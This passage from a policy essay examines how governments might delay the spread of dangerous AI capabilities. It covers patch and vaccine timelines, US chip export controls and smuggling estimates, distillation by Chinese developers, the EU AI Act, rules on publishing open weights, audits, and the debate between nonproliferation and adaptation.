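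Mozilla can shorten R by itself, and it has already moved to weekly releases. Keeping fixes private until release would help more, but only if nobody hears about them. Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was, before the patch was public (*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). U is harder to change because it depends on millions of users and on manufacturers with little reason to hurry. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's researchers are particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. So the same open-weight model could be used against browser users for about a week after each fix becomes public, and against router owners for about two months.

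A vaccine takes far longer to develop than a patch. Amodei estimates that it takes years, based on Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid-19 vaccines. If the low end is 24 months, and a dangerous biological ability becomes freely available six months after defenders first get it, an attacker could act 24 − 6 = 18 months before the vaccine was ready, even if defenders started work on the first day.

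In practice, vaccine makers couldn't start on the first day, because they usually need to know which virus they are facing. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone attacks, but work on a vaccine for a new virus has to wait until doctors detect the outbreak. The six-month head start therefore does little for the vaccine, and the delay is close to the full 24 months. Amodei's estimate may be too pessimistic, since regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But 11 months is still a long time in a pandemic, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer.

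A head start in biology is more useful for defenses that don't depend on knowing the virus. RAND recommends managing access to dangerous information, screening DNA and RNA orders, detecting misuse early, responding quickly, and being able to trace an attack to its source. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These defenses also take time to build. For example, the White House's new policy on DNA screening needs about 11 months to take full effect, longer than the current lag in hacking.

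## Public controls on chips, copying and release

Governments can give defenders more time by slowing the spread of capabilities. They can restrict the chips that developers train on, punish copying, set conditions for publishing weights and require tests. The United States has gone furthest with chips.

### Chips bought, rented and smuggled

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls target a rival state rather than criminals, but they also affect containment because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers that rely heavily on American chips. If those developers train their models later, everyone who downloads the models also gets them later.

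For years Chinese companies could instead rent computing power outside China, apparently legally. A 2023 rule barred exporting chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

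On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a license to send these chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows the center will provide Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing power. The cutoff is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

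The rule relies on customer checks. If a data center won't say enough about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows it needs a license, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts many shipments to American companies there.

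The rule has gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see. The operator of the two largest data centers in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. To apply the exemption, BIS would have to verify what such a customer runs on the chips. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States.

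At the same time, BIS formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed an export control on the weights of the most capable closed models. US export rules are therefore tightening for the chips that train frontier models and loosening for the finished weights, which are much easier to take abroad.

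Smugglers have avoided the controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods:

- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave about 530,000.
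- It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one probably handled. This gave about 700,000.

The two methods share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

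The controls still have an effect. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without action. Those chips would have provided considerably more computing power than smugglers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power it can use to train the most advanced models. It expects each 10% of rented power that the new rule blocks to set China's computing power back a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would set it back five or six months. The delay to China's models would probably be shorter, since developers can also copy other models.

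It is too early to see this effect. According to Lin Feng in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule and that the new rule could push it into 2027. The rule probably didn't cause the original delay, because Z.AI had planned to release the model in November and existing data centers can keep serving Chinese customers until February. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power.

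### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China in computing power vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about 16 times, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese firms, and tests two policies. The looser one would let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. The stricter one would stop smuggling and most foreign rentals and withdraw licenses for H200 sales.

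| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell more chips under looser controls, argues that strict controls push China to make its own chips sooner. If strict controls were the only reason Chinese production grew quickly, the US would have a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls would give it a much bigger lead until then.

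Fast growth at Huawei would start from a low base. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

It is also uncertain whether the government will enforce its rules. The Commerce Department reportedly stalled for months before it put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, on its trade blacklist on 23 November. Congress may leave the department less discretion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to add three bills to the annual defense package. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, and another would require a way to track exported chips.

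### Punishing large-scale copying

Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind American developers despite having far less computing power. If they couldn't follow the Americans, they would be 13 to 14 months behind, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. They follow through distillation, but also by using published research, stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already shown to work. Stopping distillation alone would therefore add less than seven months to the gap.

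In July 2026, during the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Trump administration distinguished two kinds of distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials regard making smaller, cheaper models as legitimate but treat covert, industrial-scale copying as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, were "on the table". Exporters need a license to send a listed company goods or technology covered by US export rules.

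Z.AI's record suggests a listing does little by itself. Commerce listed the company in January 2025, but Z.AI later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and, according to Anthropic, collected millions of exchanges with Claude. Financial sanctions would hurt more, because they generally bar Americans from doing business with the target. They might deter a company that wants foreign customers and investors, but they would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

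Identity checks on customers act before the copying happens. The November rule makes chip suppliers find out whom a data center serves, but it puts no similar duty on companies that sell a model's answers. A law requiring every American developer to check its customers would work better than one company's checks, because a copier blocked by one developer would find it harder to switch to a laxer one, as Z.AI apparently did. Copiers could still get past the checks by using resellers or stolen accounts, and the checks would inconvenience honest customers.

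Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin Feng that measures against distillation will affect Chinese developers sooner than chip controls will. Developers use copied answers mainly to refine existing models, while training new ones takes large amounts of computing power. Moonshot says K3 improved because of changes to its design, not distillation. If most Chinese progress also comes from design changes, measures against distillation will barely lengthen the capability lag.

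### Conditions on publishing weights

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, even if the weights are public. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

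The Act does not forbid publishing weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it.

The code also allows some duties to lapse as capabilities spread. A developer doesn't have to follow its security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from such a model. But each stronger open-weight release frees more closed models from those commitments.

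The Act's threshold also weakens as training requires less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a year after one model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about 1.7 × 10^24. The newer model would be just as capable but below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but must first notice it.

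The US government chose to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the most capable open-weight models and be ready to act if the risks grew. The agency based this advice on the marginal risk at the time, well before GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer may open a model only as far as it can show that doing so is safe. They want government safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. This would replace a system in which each company judges its own model, but it would constrain only developers that those governments can regulate. The developer of a strong model also might never be able to show that publishing it is safe,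 since people can remove its refusals.

In 2026 the US debate turned to Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes an immediate ban, because a ban couldn't recall weights already downloaded and would look arbitrary without published evidence. It proposes that the government first test Chinese models, then set standards, and then restrict models that fail. The Commerce Department could stop American companies from hosting them under the same power it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

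Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes an outright ban because American companies benefit from these models, which are cheap, good at security work and able to run on a company's own machines. Anthropic also opposes a ban, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The most serious weakness of a ban is that it would take the models away from companies that obey the law, while a criminal could keep using a private copy.

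A restriction works better if it applies before a model is published, and China's government is better placed than the American government to impose one on Chinese developers. Uren points to reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. He doubts that it will let Chinese companies keep publishing tools that anyone could use for serious hacking. If Beijing did stop them, the capability lag would grow much more than under an American ban, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

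### Audits and talks between governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

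An outside auditor can check claims that the public now has to trust, such as whether a company delayed a training run. But the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire their auditors. Until then, it is unclear what would make a company fail an audit. The six companies also don't include any Chinese developer or Amazon, which published the leading American open-weight model two days before the announcement.

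The draft FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

Common rules for American and Chinese developers are further off, and the agreements reported so far do not settle who may publish a model. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be. Voice of America reported that Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but that neither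 side put this in a written statement.

Amodei thinks mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. He believes limited cooperation with China on biological weapons is possible, because China also has an interest in preventing an attack.

### Why a rule for every rival changes the incentives

A voluntary promise does not change a developer's incentives. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100, and strict safeguards cost each of them 5. If one drops its safeguards, it wins 65 and its rival keeps 35. Each developer that drops its safeguards also costs both developers 10, through scandals or the risk of a disaster.

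| | Rival is strict | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| You are strict | 50 − 5 = 45 | 35 − 5 − 10 = 20 |
| You are careless | 65 − 10 = 55 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

A developer earns 10 more by being careless, whatever the rival does. Both therefore end up with 30, although both would prefer 45. Even a developer that sincerely promises to be strict has a reason to break the promise.

A law changes the payoffs if the average penalty for breaking it is more than 10. If a regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to be above 40. Each company then earns more with strict safeguards whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. Both also earn more than they would without the law. This explains why Anthropic and OpenAI can lobby for common rules while saying they can't follow the same rules alone, though a leading company may also hope that regulation will slow its rivals.

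Developers beyond the law's reach can attract customers who dislike the restrictions, which gives the companies that obey a growing reason to lobby against the law. They can also publish weights, so even a few such developers can undo much of the law's benefit. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, a law that completely stopped 15 of the 20 developers would still leave a 23 per cent chance of a dangerous release, down from 64 per cent.

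Governments can influence AI developers outside their borders by controlling access to things those developers need. The EU requires companies to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market, and the US can withhold chips. These methods work best on companies that want foreign customers or can't get computing power elsewhere. They would do little against a secret military project with its own chips.

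Amodei says that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants export controls to widen that lead. ChinaTalk argues that the US has more room to slow down than that, because Chinese developers learn from new American models and would slow down too if American companies held those models back for longer. By this reasoning, the US could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

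In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a larger lead would make the US regulate. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. A government that always wants a bigger lead can put off regulation indefinitely.

### Limiting the spread or preparing for it

The best-known case for limiting the spread of advanced AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They think states can deter one another from reckless AI projects, partly by threatening sabotage. Terrorists willing to die can't be deterred that way, so they have to be kept from getting dangerous AI. The three therefore want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and developers to guard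 the weights of dangerous models closely.

Toner (2025) answers this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that as the cost of reproducing an ability falls, governments would have to control more and more people, which would eventually require very intrusive surveillance. She suggests preparing for an ability in the period before it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer.

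Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also argue that restrictions make society fragile, because one failure can affect everyone if they all depend on a few closed models. They would put most defenses where attacks happen, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can reasonably reply that in biology, defenses such as vaccines take so long to develop that even a short restriction may be very valuable. Toner's side can answer that a restriction that will eventually fail is dangerous if governments rely on it instead of preparing.

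Both sides also worry about concentrated power. If only a few people can use dangerous models, someone has to decide who they are. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how suddenly a government can use this power, and vetted-access programs give similar power to companies. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this dangerous in itself because a few firms and officials would control a technology that everyone else needs.

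Publishing model weights would only partly solve this. Parrack points out that whoever has more chips can run more AI workers and experiments, so a government or company with a huge stock keeps its advantage even if everyone has the same model. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian state will use a powerful model to repress its people or dominate other countries, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. But chip controls also concentrate power, because they leave most of the world's advanced computing capacity with American companies.

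The two approaches can work together because controls can lengthen the buffer. If dangerous biological abilities spread six or seven months after they first appeared, a defense that takes 11 months to set up, like the new US policy on DNA screening, would come too late. A delay of 13 or 14 months, ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers that couldn't follow American ones, would be long enough for screening, though perhaps not for a vaccine. These lags describe general ability, and nobody has published a comparable series for biology.

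Preparation also depends on noticing when the buffer starts, which requires regular tests of new frontier models. Just Security estimates that CAISI could run a robust program for $60 million a year, a twentieth of the value of Tencent's deal to rent chips in Japan.
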